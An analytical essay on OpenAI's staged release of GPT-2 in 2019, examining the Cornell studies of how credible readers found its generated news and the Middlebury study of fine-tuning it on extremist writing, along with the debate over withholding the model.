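# The partner studies in OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2

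## How GPT-2 was released in stages and what the partners were given

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that generates text, which the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had upvoted. To write, the model takes an opening from the user and repeatedly adds a likely next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. It could stay on a topic for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

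GPT-2 came in four sizes, named by their number of parameters: 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B. (OpenAI's early posts give 117M, 345M and 762M for the first three.) In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest model, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, citing the risk that people could use a good text generator to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time for discussion.

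In May 2019 OpenAI released the 355M model and named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing the smaller versions of a model first and studying their effects before publishing the larger ones. It also released a large set of texts generated by all four sizes, so that outsiders could examine the output of models they could not run. The 774M model followed in August, together with the first version of a long report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). On 5 November, nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI released the 1.5B model and an expanded version of the report.

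Much of the argument about risk concerned two techniques, fine-tuning and detection. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes like them. OpenAI had done this in February with Amazon reviews, and could then use GPT-2 to generate a review with a given star rating. Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it on whatever they like. A detector is a program that labels a text as written by a person or by a machine. Good detectors would make release less worrying, since websites could filter the model's text, but OpenAI did not consider its own good enough to use alone.

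### The four partners

From May, OpenAI also shared the two larger models privately with outside researchers. By August it had four partner institutions, each with its own question:

- Cornell University: how susceptible are people to disinformation that a language model has written?
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism: how could terrorists and extremists misuse GPT-2 online?
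- The University of Oregon: what biases does GPT-2 have? Its researchers were developing "bias probes", inputs chosen to show what kinds of output a model is disposed to produce.
- The University of Texas at Austin: how well can statistical methods detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, and does a detector built for one model work on another?

Only two of the four partners have studies in the report. The November version contains Middlebury's in Appendix D and Cornell's in Appendix E, and people from both projects share the byline with OpenAI, whose model they studied. Nobody from Oregon or Texas is an author, and their research appears only as work in progress, so their two questions had no published partner answer at the full release. The August version had neither appendix, just some early Cornell percentages and a sentence on Middlebury's fine-tuning.

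### The terms of access

OpenAI gave partners the model itself under a non-commercial licence, a secure interface for generating text from the larger models, or both. A group that holds the model can fine-tune it and inspect its workings, while a group with only the interface can study only the text it generates. Solaiman and colleagues do not say in their section on partnerships which institutions received which form of access. They mention extensive negotiation and thank the prospective partners with whom they did not reach an agreement.

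The partnership agreement, summarized in Appendix A, was fairly strict. A partner could use the model only for internal research on natural language processing, and only for the uses listed in an exhibit specific to that partner. It could not pass the model on, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

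These terms are tight for academic research. OpenAI chose the researchers, agreed the permitted uses, received monthly progress reports and read the papers before publication. On paper, it could block a study only on safety grounds, which protected partners whose findings were merely embarrassing. But the summary doesn't define safety grounds or name an outside party to settle disagreements, and almost any finding about misuse worth publishing touches on safety. The notice clause also let OpenAI end a partner's access without giving a safety reason, and a university with unlimited liability has cause to stay on good terms with the licensor. None of this is evidence that OpenAI pressured anyone, and it isn't obvious which findings it would have preferred. It had said publicly in February that the model might be dangerous, and by August it was planning to release it, so a finding in either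 direction could have been awkward. Still, the partner studies were collaborations with OpenAI and don't carry the weight of an outside audit.

Most of the terms have a decent safety justification. Nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating, so one careless partner could have ended the staged release. Solaiman and colleagues add that having more partners makes a premature release through a hack or a leak more likely. The manuscript review has a similar justification, since a paper that works out the most effective way to get propaganda from GPT-2 is useful to propagandists, and a 30-day wait is short compared with the usual delays of academic publishing. The unlimited liability is harder to defend on safety grounds, though it gives a partner a strong reason to guard the model. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, viewed the arrangement favourably, arguing that sharing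 with trusted participants reduces the advantage that closed publication gives to large research institutions.

Very few people got that benefit. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane notes that nearly all AI researchers had the same access as the general public. Some were offended that journalists had tried the model before they could. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI did not give the research community a very central role in assessing the risks and relied more on its own monitoring for misuse. One interviewee defended the choice of partners from outside the field, arguing that AI researchers can help with detection but, unlike disinformation experts, have no idea how someone might use a text generator to topple a government.

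### The grounds for full release

In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the 1.5B model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this plan. The partners therefore had at least a nominal chance to stop the release. Most of the reasons OpenAI gave in November for releasing the model came from sources other than the partners.

One was the lack of visible misuse. OpenAI had been monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. By August it had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, and those people showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and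 phishing. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers, but weak evidence about governments and the groups they sponsor, which do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They kept their monitoring method secret because sources become less reliable once the people being watched know about them. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to check the result.

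Programmers were using GPT-2 to complete code, the company Grammarly had published a paper on using it to correct grammar, and others had built chatbots, games and poetry generators. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that larger models would bring more of these benefits.

Replication by other groups weakened the case for waiting. In February, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the machine-learning site fast.ai, estimated that training such a model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. (Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost at around $20.) By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy but decided not to release it, and reported in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than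 the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published their own version, OpenGPT-2, in August.

According to Shevlane, many of the researchers who rebuilt GPT-2 did so because OpenAI had withheld it. The best-known case is Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the team only very restricted access, which did not include the largest model at that point.

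By November other laboratories had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last few months of waiting served mainly to complete this demonstration, and OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that they protected anyone from much. In its November statement, OpenAI cited one partner result as a reason to release the 1.5B model, Cornell's finding that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than text from the 774M model.

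### The dispute over withholding the model

Many AI researchers objected from the start. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that some accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and hype. EFF, the digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that withholding the full model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. It wanted OpenAI to release the full model to academics.

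The fullest argument came from Hugh Zhang's open letter of February 2019, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons. But deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop, so the best defence is publicity. Zhang also thought the samples too incoherent for a malicious user to exploit, though according to a correction to the letter, typical output was closer to OpenAI's chosen examples than the letter had first suggested. If OpenAI believed a delay was necessary, Zhang wrote, it should commit to a release date. OpenAI ended up doing something similar, but without committing to a date.

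The Photoshop comparison is weaker for text produced in bulk. Public awareness helps a reader who is inspecting one suspicious article, but it does less against the spam and fake comments on OpenAI's list, where the damage comes from volume. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, questioned the premise that access to AI is good in itself.

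Zellers and the Grover team made a different case for openness, arguing that a model that generates fake news is also good at detecting it, so defenders need the generator. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the benefits but replied that releasing a model also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that both sides were borrowing from computer security. OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, which gives the maker time to write a patch. GPT-2 had no equivalent of a patch, so the delay was useful only for the study and discussion that took place during it.

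OpenAI gave a new account of the decision in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can, to arrive suddenly. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on present systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 this way. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next one.

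Miles Brundage, second author on the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, publicly objected to OpenAI's new account. He had left the company in October 2024, complaining of growing limits on what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He wrote that none of this depended on expecting AGI to come suddenly. He worried that the new account set a burden of proof that would let a company keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

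Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 documents mostly support his account of the motive. The February announcement discusses people using a text generator for fraud and propaganda, and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI's version also has some support. The same announcement describes GPT-2 as possibly the beginning of safety concerns that would grow, and in the November statement OpenAI says openly that it wanted a test case. The release was therefore partly a rehearsal for later models, which is consistent with expecting those models to arrive gradually.

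The absence of any known disaster does not settle whether OpenAI was too cautious. In a post that TechCrunch quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage granted that immediate release "prob. would have been OK" in hindsight, but denied that this made it responsible given what OpenAI knew at the time. If OpenAI waited, it could still release the model later, but it could not withdraw the model after release. The delay mainly affected researchers outside the four partner institutions, who had no access to the full model for nine months unless they built their own.

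## Cornell: how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of Politiwatch and a campaigner for digital rights, tested whether people would believe news stories that GPT-2 had written. They described their first experiment in an article for Foreign Affairs, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false story by hand and has the model write the rest. The opening contains the false claim, and the rest only has to look enough like journalism, with quotes and details in the right places, for the reader to accept it.

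### Hand-picked stories

In the summer of 2019, Kreps and McCain gave the 355M model, then the largest public version, the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They chose the three continuations that seemed most convincing out of 20. In an online survey, about 500 people each read the two real paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the article or one of the three continuations, and said how credible the text was.

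Of the people who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible continuation and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of the real article's readers would have shared it on social media, and the rate for the least credible continuation was statistically indistinguishable.

Kreps and McCain repeated the survey with the two larger models. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers judged the hand-picked stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355M model and about 75% of the time for the 774M and 1.5B models, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article. But each story had only about 100 readers, so its percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and there could still be a real difference between the generated stories and the real article.

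OpenAI's August announcement gave only two figures, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times, and said that people found GPT-2's text "almost as convincing" as the Times. The 72% was for the best of three stories, which had themselves been picked as the best of 20. They were written by the 355M model, not the 774M model that OpenAI was releasing that day. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) overstated the result further, reporting that readers on average took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as Times articles. The 355M model's average was 66%, and Kreps and McCain had asked whether the stories were credible, not whether they were genuine.

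Solaiman and colleagues describe the hand-picking in two ways. In one footnote, the researchers keep the most readable three or four of 20 outputs per model, and in another they keep the best two or three of 25. The methods *Appendix* (2020) to a later journal article explains part of the difference. Kreps and McCain used three stories from the 355M model and four from each larger model. Two of those four came from a one-sentence opening and two from a two-sentence opening, so "best two" probably refers to a single length of opening. The discrepancy between 20 and 25 remains, and it matters a little because keeping two stories in 25 is much stricter than keeping four in 20, and strict selection makes a model look better.

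The selection was also less strict than it sounds. The *Appendix* gives examples of the obvious errors for which the researchers rejected stories. One story called Congressman Ted Lieu the chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist, and another explained DPRK as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the stories that the survey's readers saw. If anything, this makes the result more striking, since a majority of readers accepted each of the three 355M stories despite the mistakes.

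The comparison between model sizes is rough, however. Every story began with genuine Times prose and readers rated the whole text, so some of the credibility belongs to the Times reporter. The 355M stories all had the longer opening, while half the stories from the larger models had the shorter one. Kreps and McCain also surveyed different people for each model, on different dates. (The dates in the *Appendix* conflict: its text puts the 774M survey in September, but OpenAI had already published the result in August, so the August date in its table of respondents is more plausible.)

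### The October follow-up

Hand-picking stories hides how often a model fails, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in October 2019 without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same article about the ship. A short program called StoryCleaner deleted advertising and newsletter lines, cut each story where the model had marked its end, and removed any unfinished last paragraph, but it did not reject any stories. Kreps and McCain then recruited about 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person one story.

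Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and scaled the total, which could run from 3 to 12, to a credibility index from 1 to 10. If the scaling was linear, the index is the total minus 2, so a reader who answered 3 to all three questions ("somewhat believable" and so on) has an index of 7.

| Model | Readers | Mean index (1 to 10) | Average answer (1 to 4) | Gain over the next smaller model |
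|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 203 | 6.07 | 2.69 | |
| 774M | 199 | 6.72 | 2.91 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 207 | 6.91 | 2.97 | 0.19 |

The average answer for the two larger models was close to "somewhat", and no human had chosen the stories. The gain of 0.65 is equivalent to 65 in every 100 readers raising one of their three answers by one point, and the gain of 0.19 is equivalent to 19 in every 100 doing so.

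The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two. The difference between 774M and 1.5B was not statistically significant, but the models may still differ, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The *Appendix* contains enough information to estimate the range of differences consistent with the data. It reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to several questions move together. For three questions, alpha equals 9c/V, where c is the average covariance between the questions and V is the variance of the total. For the 774M model, alpha is 0.81 and c is 0.34, so V is about 3.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.9 points. The 1.5B figures are nearly identical.

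With 200 readers per model, the standard error of the difference is then about 0.19, as large as the difference, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly -0.2 to 0.6. The 1.5B model might have been slightly worse than the 774M model, or it might have beaten the 774M model by almost as much as that model beat the 355M. If the gap stayed at 0.19, Kreps and McCain would have needed about 800 readers per model to make it statistically significant.

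By the same arithmetic, the results suggest diminishing returns but don't establish them. Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters, so the two gains can be fairly compared. The first gain is 0.46 larger than the second, with a standard error of about 0.34. If the true gains were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six.

Kreps and McCain noticed that the 1.5B model did better at the top of the scale. Of 200 readers, 19 gave its stories a perfect score, against 14 for the 774M model, and another 19 and 14 gave a 9. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the larger model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories, which would matter to a propagandist who discards the weak ones. But a difference of five readers in 200 is well within chance. A test in the *Appendix* that compared the full spread of scores showed no difference between the two models (p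 = 0.96), although such tests are poor at detecting differences at the extremes.

The follow-up also led to a correction. In August, Solaiman and colleagues had reported that one hand-picked 774M story scored higher than the real article and the 1.5B stories. In a November footnote, they wrote that this can happen, but that the follow-up had found 1.5B "generally superior". Both findings can be true, because one good story from the smaller model can score higher than several from the larger. But "generally superior" is strong wording for a difference that wasn't significant.

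### Why readers forgave mistakes

Kreps and McCain asked people why they found a story credible or not. Many could not follow the logic of the text. Some caught factual errors, such as the United States being left off the UN Security Council, and one reader of a story from the 355M model objected that it described two long nuclear wars between America and North Korea. Others praised the sources or found the story well researched.

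Readers who noticed errors or missing sources often still rated the story as credible because the events sounded plausible. Kreps and McCain repeated the point in a later Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, writing that people can spot grammatical or factual mistakes and still conclude that the story is authentic. Solaiman and colleagues used this to explain why the gap between models was so small. Accuracy ratings rose more with model size than ratings for believability and clarity did, but believability mattered more to readers' overall judgement.

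The explanation fits the comments, but it may depend heavily on the subject of the story. Few Americans know much about North Korean shipping, and several respondents reasoned that almost anything could happen under President Trump. Readers might have been less forgiving of a story about their own town. Because the study tested only one topic, it can't show whether the gap between models would be wider where people know enough to catch mistakes.

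The follow-up's other weaknesses are less serious. Kreps and McCain tested the models in sequence, but all within two days, so the news is unlikely to have changed the answers much. The respondents were better educated and more Democratic than the country, and Kreps and McCain thought this might have made them more critical. The share with a college degree also rose slightly across the groups, from 58% for the 355M model to 64% for the 1.5B. If graduates are harder to fool, this would hide a little of the larger model's advantage. The lack of a human-written story matters more, because without one nobody can tell whether 6.91 is close to what a real Times article would have scored.

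None of the respondents wrote that a machine might be the author. But few people in 2019 would have thought of that possibility unprompted, and Kreps and McCain hadn't asked about authorship.

### The small increment as a reason for release

OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the two studies. In August it wrote that the Cornell result, together with evidence about the Grover model, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it wrote that the newer Cornell result made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the increase in credibility over the 774M model "seems low". OpenAI had moved from considering how credible the text was to considering how much its credibility had increased. Nothing in the October data suggested that people had become harder to fool.

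The switch has a good defence. The 774M model had been public since August, and OpenAI could not take it back. Anyone who wanted to publish huge numbers of stories scoring 6.72 could already do so, so the right question for OpenAI in November was how much more credible the 1.5B model's stories would be.

If a developer applies this reasoning repeatedly, with each release as the baseline for the next, small increments can add up to a large one. Twenty steps of 0.19 would raise the score from the 355M model's 6.07 to 9.87, almost the top of the scale, and the developer could truthfully report at every step that the increment was low. Staged release makes this problem worse because the developer also chooses the size of the steps. If OpenAI had released a model of 1.1 billion parameters in between, both increments would probably have been smaller than 0.19.

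The argument about increments therefore applies mainly to earlier releases, where the record is less reassuring. The step from 355M to 774M brought the larger measured gain, and the only significant one between neighbouring sizes. Kreps and McCain measured it properly only in October, after the 774M model was out. When OpenAI made the August decision, it had the hand-picked results, which rose from about 66% to about 75%, and it said they made it more cautious.

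A developer could guard against this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the first model released or a human-written article, and deciding in advance how much credibility would be too much. The 1.5B model's gain over the 355M model is 0.84, which seems less negligible than 0.19. OpenAI didn't specify a credibility limit in either of its statements, and choosing one in 2019 would have been hard because nobody knew how a point on the credibility index translated into harm.

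The weakest part of the November reasoning, more than the arithmetic, is the assumption that harm depends on how credible the average story is. Without it, a small increase in credibility doesn't imply a small increase in harm. For someone producing text in bulk, it may matter more that a script can now do the work of an editor, because having fewer unusable stories saves labour even if the usable ones are no more convincing than before. But if such stories don't change readers' opinions at all, even a large increase in credibility might be harmless.

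### Whether credible stories change minds

Kreps and McCain had evidence on this before the full release, from another experiment they ran with 1,506 people in September 2019. They published it with the other two experiments in a political science journal, with Brundage, then at OpenAI, as a co-author. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) discloses his employment and states that Kreps paid for the research from personal research funds and that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

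The stories were about a caravan of Central American migrants. Participants read a real story from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, a story that the 1.5B model wrote from the same opening, or the machine-written story with a warning that it might contain false information and AI-generated content. Two people had ranked the model's outputs by quality so that the experiment used the best ones.

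Partisans found the real story that suited their politics the most credible, even without the outlet's name on it. The warning lowered both Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the story based on the Huffington Post. It didn't lower Democrats' trust in the one based on Fox, which they already distrusted. None of the stories changed people's views on a border wall or on how much immigration the country should allow. In a summary for other political scientists, Kreps and colleagues concluded that a story can sound credible without persuading people, at least on the topics they studied.

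This would have been a better argument for releasing the 1.5B model than the increment of 0.19, but OpenAI's November statement doesn't mention it. The evidence is limited, though, because people had firm opinions on immigration and one article is little exposure. In their commentary for Brookings, Kreps and McCain add that Russia's propagandists in 2016 were trying to entrench attitudes rather than change them, and that a flood of noise might make people stop listening to the news. Both effects are possible, but an experiment that looks for changes of mind after one story would miss them.

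The journal article also claims more broadly that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine-written from human-written text. Its experiments don't quite support this, because participants rated credibility rather than guessing who wrote the text. Solaiman and colleagues describe better evidence from Daphne Ippolito and others. Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance at guessing the author, while university students who had first gone through several examples did much better. The signs that people could learn to spot in GPT-2's text soon became rarer. By 2020, according to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had written news stories that most readers attributed to humans.

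Later researchers measured persuasion directly and across many more models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people in a survey experiment. Some participants read one of these messages, others read a message by a human writer, and a control group gave their opinions without reading any. Compared with the control group, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, whereas Kreps and colleagues had found no clear effect. The choice of issue may explain some of the difference, since the messages had much more effect on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action. The messages also argued for a policy, while the Cornell stories were imitation news.

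Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, or about 0.9 points per doubling. Each doubling brought the same gain but needed twice as many parameters as the last. Returns diminished less sharply than the Cornell results suggested, where the second doubling brought less than a third of the gain from the first. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models more often wrote coherently and kept to the assigned topic. This likely explains the pattern, because size no longer predicted persuasiveness after they adjusted for it. The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence, so a ceiling for short written messages seemed near. GPT-2 was far below that ceiling, and Cornell's readers complained about stories that made no sense. This suggests that the small gain in October came more from a small sample than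 from a real plateau.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of one model's effect remained a month later. Training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its persuasive effect by 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in scale but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. Cornell's readers had likewise found inaccurate stories credible, as long as the events sounded plausible.

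Of these results, the most relevant to decisions about publishing a model involves a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would most change a person's mind, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as that of a far larger commercial model. Kreps and McCain had tested GPT-2 as OpenAI supplied it, adding only a program to remove advertisements, so their index could not measure how much more convincing the model might become once other people had a copy to modify.

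## Middlebury: GPT-2 fine-tuned on extremist writing

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of CTEC, Middlebury's terrorism research centre, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing to see whether it would produce propaganda that kept to an ideology. Their study, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* (October 2019), is Appendix D of the report by Solaiman and colleagues.

The Middlebury researchers had a different threat in mind from Cornell's false news story. They argue that extremists may not care much about fake news as such, but often crowd into conversations that other people have started, under popular YouTube videos, on Reddit and 4chan, and in Facebook groups. Their comments have to respond roughly to the original post, push their ideology, and appear in large numbers, but they don't have to be accurate or well argued.

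Writing extremist texts by hand takes time, and a language model could remove that limit if its output stayed consistent with a group's ideology. Newhouse and his colleagues thought a group could use such a model to introduce possible recruits to its ideology and to signal to existing members by inserting very extreme text into ordinary conversations. They expected that a group could make such a model by fine-tuning GPT-2 on a few long texts of its choosing.

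### Four collections and four models

The researchers assembled four collections of texts. The white supremacist collection consisted of manifestos by five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, and the jihadist collection consisted of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. Recent anarchist and Marxist-Leninist extremists are less prominent in the West, so those two collections relied on lesser-known manifestos, magazine articles and political philosophy, including works by Lenin and Mao. A model that imitates a mass shooter's manifesto is a propaganda tool, so it is more alarming than one that imitates Lenin, which mostly produces the kind of writing already found in libraries.

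They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each collection and generated about 50 texts from each copy. Every text started from the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. Three times, the researchers gave the model the last sentence of its own output as a new opening, and they then joined the four pieces. This tested whether the model would stay on its subject over a longer text. Because all four models started from the same phrase, consistent differences between their texts come from the fine-tuning and not from the prompt.

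In describing their method, the Middlebury researchers don't say which size of GPT-2 they used, and they did not compare sizes. This limits what the study could contribute to a decision about the 1.5B model in particular.

### Keywords and topics as stand-ins for ideology

The researchers read the outputs and found them mostly consistent with the source texts. But they knew which model had written each output, and they wanted a less subjective measure. Since nobody has a reliable way to score a text's ideology, they used two proxies.

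One was distinctive vocabulary, which Newhouse and his colleagues measured with a standard score called tf-idf (term frequency-inverse document frequency). It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document scores zero, however often it is repeated, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A word scores high if it occurs often in one document and never in the others. Newhouse and his colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each ideology. The original GPT-2's terms covered a wide range of subjects, while each fine-tuned model's terms fitted the ideology of its collection.

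The other proxy was topic clustering, in which an algorithm sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, without information about their source. The researchers used two such algorithms. They set the first, Latent Semantic Analysis, to assign each output to one of four topics, and the outputs clustered clearly by ideology.

An algorithm set to find four topics will find four in almost any collection of texts, so the number of clusters is not evidence of anything. The match between the clusters and the four ideologies is some evidence, since the algorithm could have divided the texts differently, for example by style or sentence length.

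The second algorithm, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which represents each topic as a list of likely words, separated the ideologies less clearly. Only two of the four stand out in its word lists, although Newhouse and his colleagues report a clear division, with right-wing extremism "the only topic not immediately apparent". One list is plainly Marxist-Leninist and another plainly jihadist. A third consists almost entirely of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the last has "anarchist" alongside "European" and "nation", as if the algorithm had merged the anarchist and white supremacist texts.

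Both proxies measure vocabulary, and a text can have an ideology's vocabulary without its views. The researchers found that one output from the white supremacist model spent several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because the model had picked up opponents' arguments that one of the manifestos sets out in order to rebut them. A recruiter would notice this problem, but it would hardly affect a keyword count.

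Neither proxy can rule out copying. A model that had memorised its collection and repeated whole paragraphs would do extremely well on both, since its vocabulary would match the source. The risk was real here because the collections were small and the researchers trained each model for 500 epochs, where an epoch normally means one full pass through the texts. They write that they chose this number to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples, but they don't report checking for it. They could have searched the outputs for long strings of words that also occur in the sources. Whether the models copied matters for the threat they describe, because the advantage of a generator is that it writes something new each time. A propagandist can already paste old paragraphs into a forum without one, and a platform can easily block text it has seen before.

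The models were also fine-tuned on manifestos, speeches and books, although the worry was about short comments on other people's posts. Two of the three researchers later acknowledged in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) that the fine-tuned text "always retained manifesto-esque tone and grammar". A reply to a YouTube video in that style would attract attention but might not attract recruits, and the Middlebury study didn't measure persuasion.

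The study did establish the narrower point that fine-tuning shifts GPT-2's output strongly towards a chosen body of extremist writing. According to McGuffie and Newhouse, the training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to imitate the resources of a group without state support.

### The Grover test

The researchers also tested whether existing detectors would catch this text. They used the largest version of the fake-news model Grover through its public web page. They ran it zero-shot, meaning without first training it on examples from the models whose text it was judging.

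Grover classified the original GPT-2's text far more accurately than the fine-tuned text, most of which it labelled as human. It almost always labelled human-written text correctly. The researchers described their sample as small and their results as initial, and concluded that real-time detection of fake extremist text was still unrealistic.

Grover's developers had warned that it might do badly zero-shot, but that it improves rapidly after training on even a few outputs from the model it is trying to detect. The test therefore represents the defender's position at the start of a campaign, before anyone has collected samples. A platform that had identified one propaganda account could train a detector on that account's posts and would probably be better at detecting the others.

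### Whether a few flags are enough for suspicion

Despite Grover's poor performance, Newhouse and his colleagues argue that a detector can be useful even if it misses most machine-written texts, as long as experts can trust it to label human texts correctly. If it flags even 1% or 2% of the texts from one person or network, the experts would then have reasonable grounds to suspect a language model.

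This is a clever argument, because an investigator can check whether a thousand posts together have more flags than expected. In August, OpenAI had in mind a filter that has to decide about each post, and wrote that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

The number it should be depends on the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-written. For 1,000 texts from one network, the expected numbers of flags are:

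| Who wrote the 1,000 texts | Share the detector flags | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2% | 20 |
| Machine | 1% | 10 |
| Humans | 0.1% | 1 |
| Humans | 1% | 10 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the argument works very well, because a human network would produce about one flag and a machine network 10 or 20. At a rate of 1%, a human network would also produce about 10 flags, so the count wouldn't distinguish it from a machine network with 10. A human network would get 20 or more flags by chance only about once in 300 times. But an analyst who screened several thousand networks would still find a fair number of human ones with that many flags, possibly more than the machine ones if few extremists use language models.

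The detector's usefulness therefore depends on whether "near-100%" accuracy on human text means 99.9% or 99%, and a small sample isn't enough to distinguish the two. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would classify 100 human texts without error more than a third of the time. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test about 300 human texts with no errors, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

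The calculation also assumes that false positives are scattered evenly, which they probably aren't. A person who writes in an odd or repetitive style may trigger the detector repeatedly, and many people on extremist forums write that way. The calculation should therefore use the false positive rate for real extremists' posts, which might be higher than the rate for ordinary prose. Propagandists can also mix machine text with their own. If a model wrote only 100 of a network's 1,000 texts, a detector that caught 2% of those 100 would flag two of them, in addition to the one false positive expected from the human texts. Three flags would be weak evidence.

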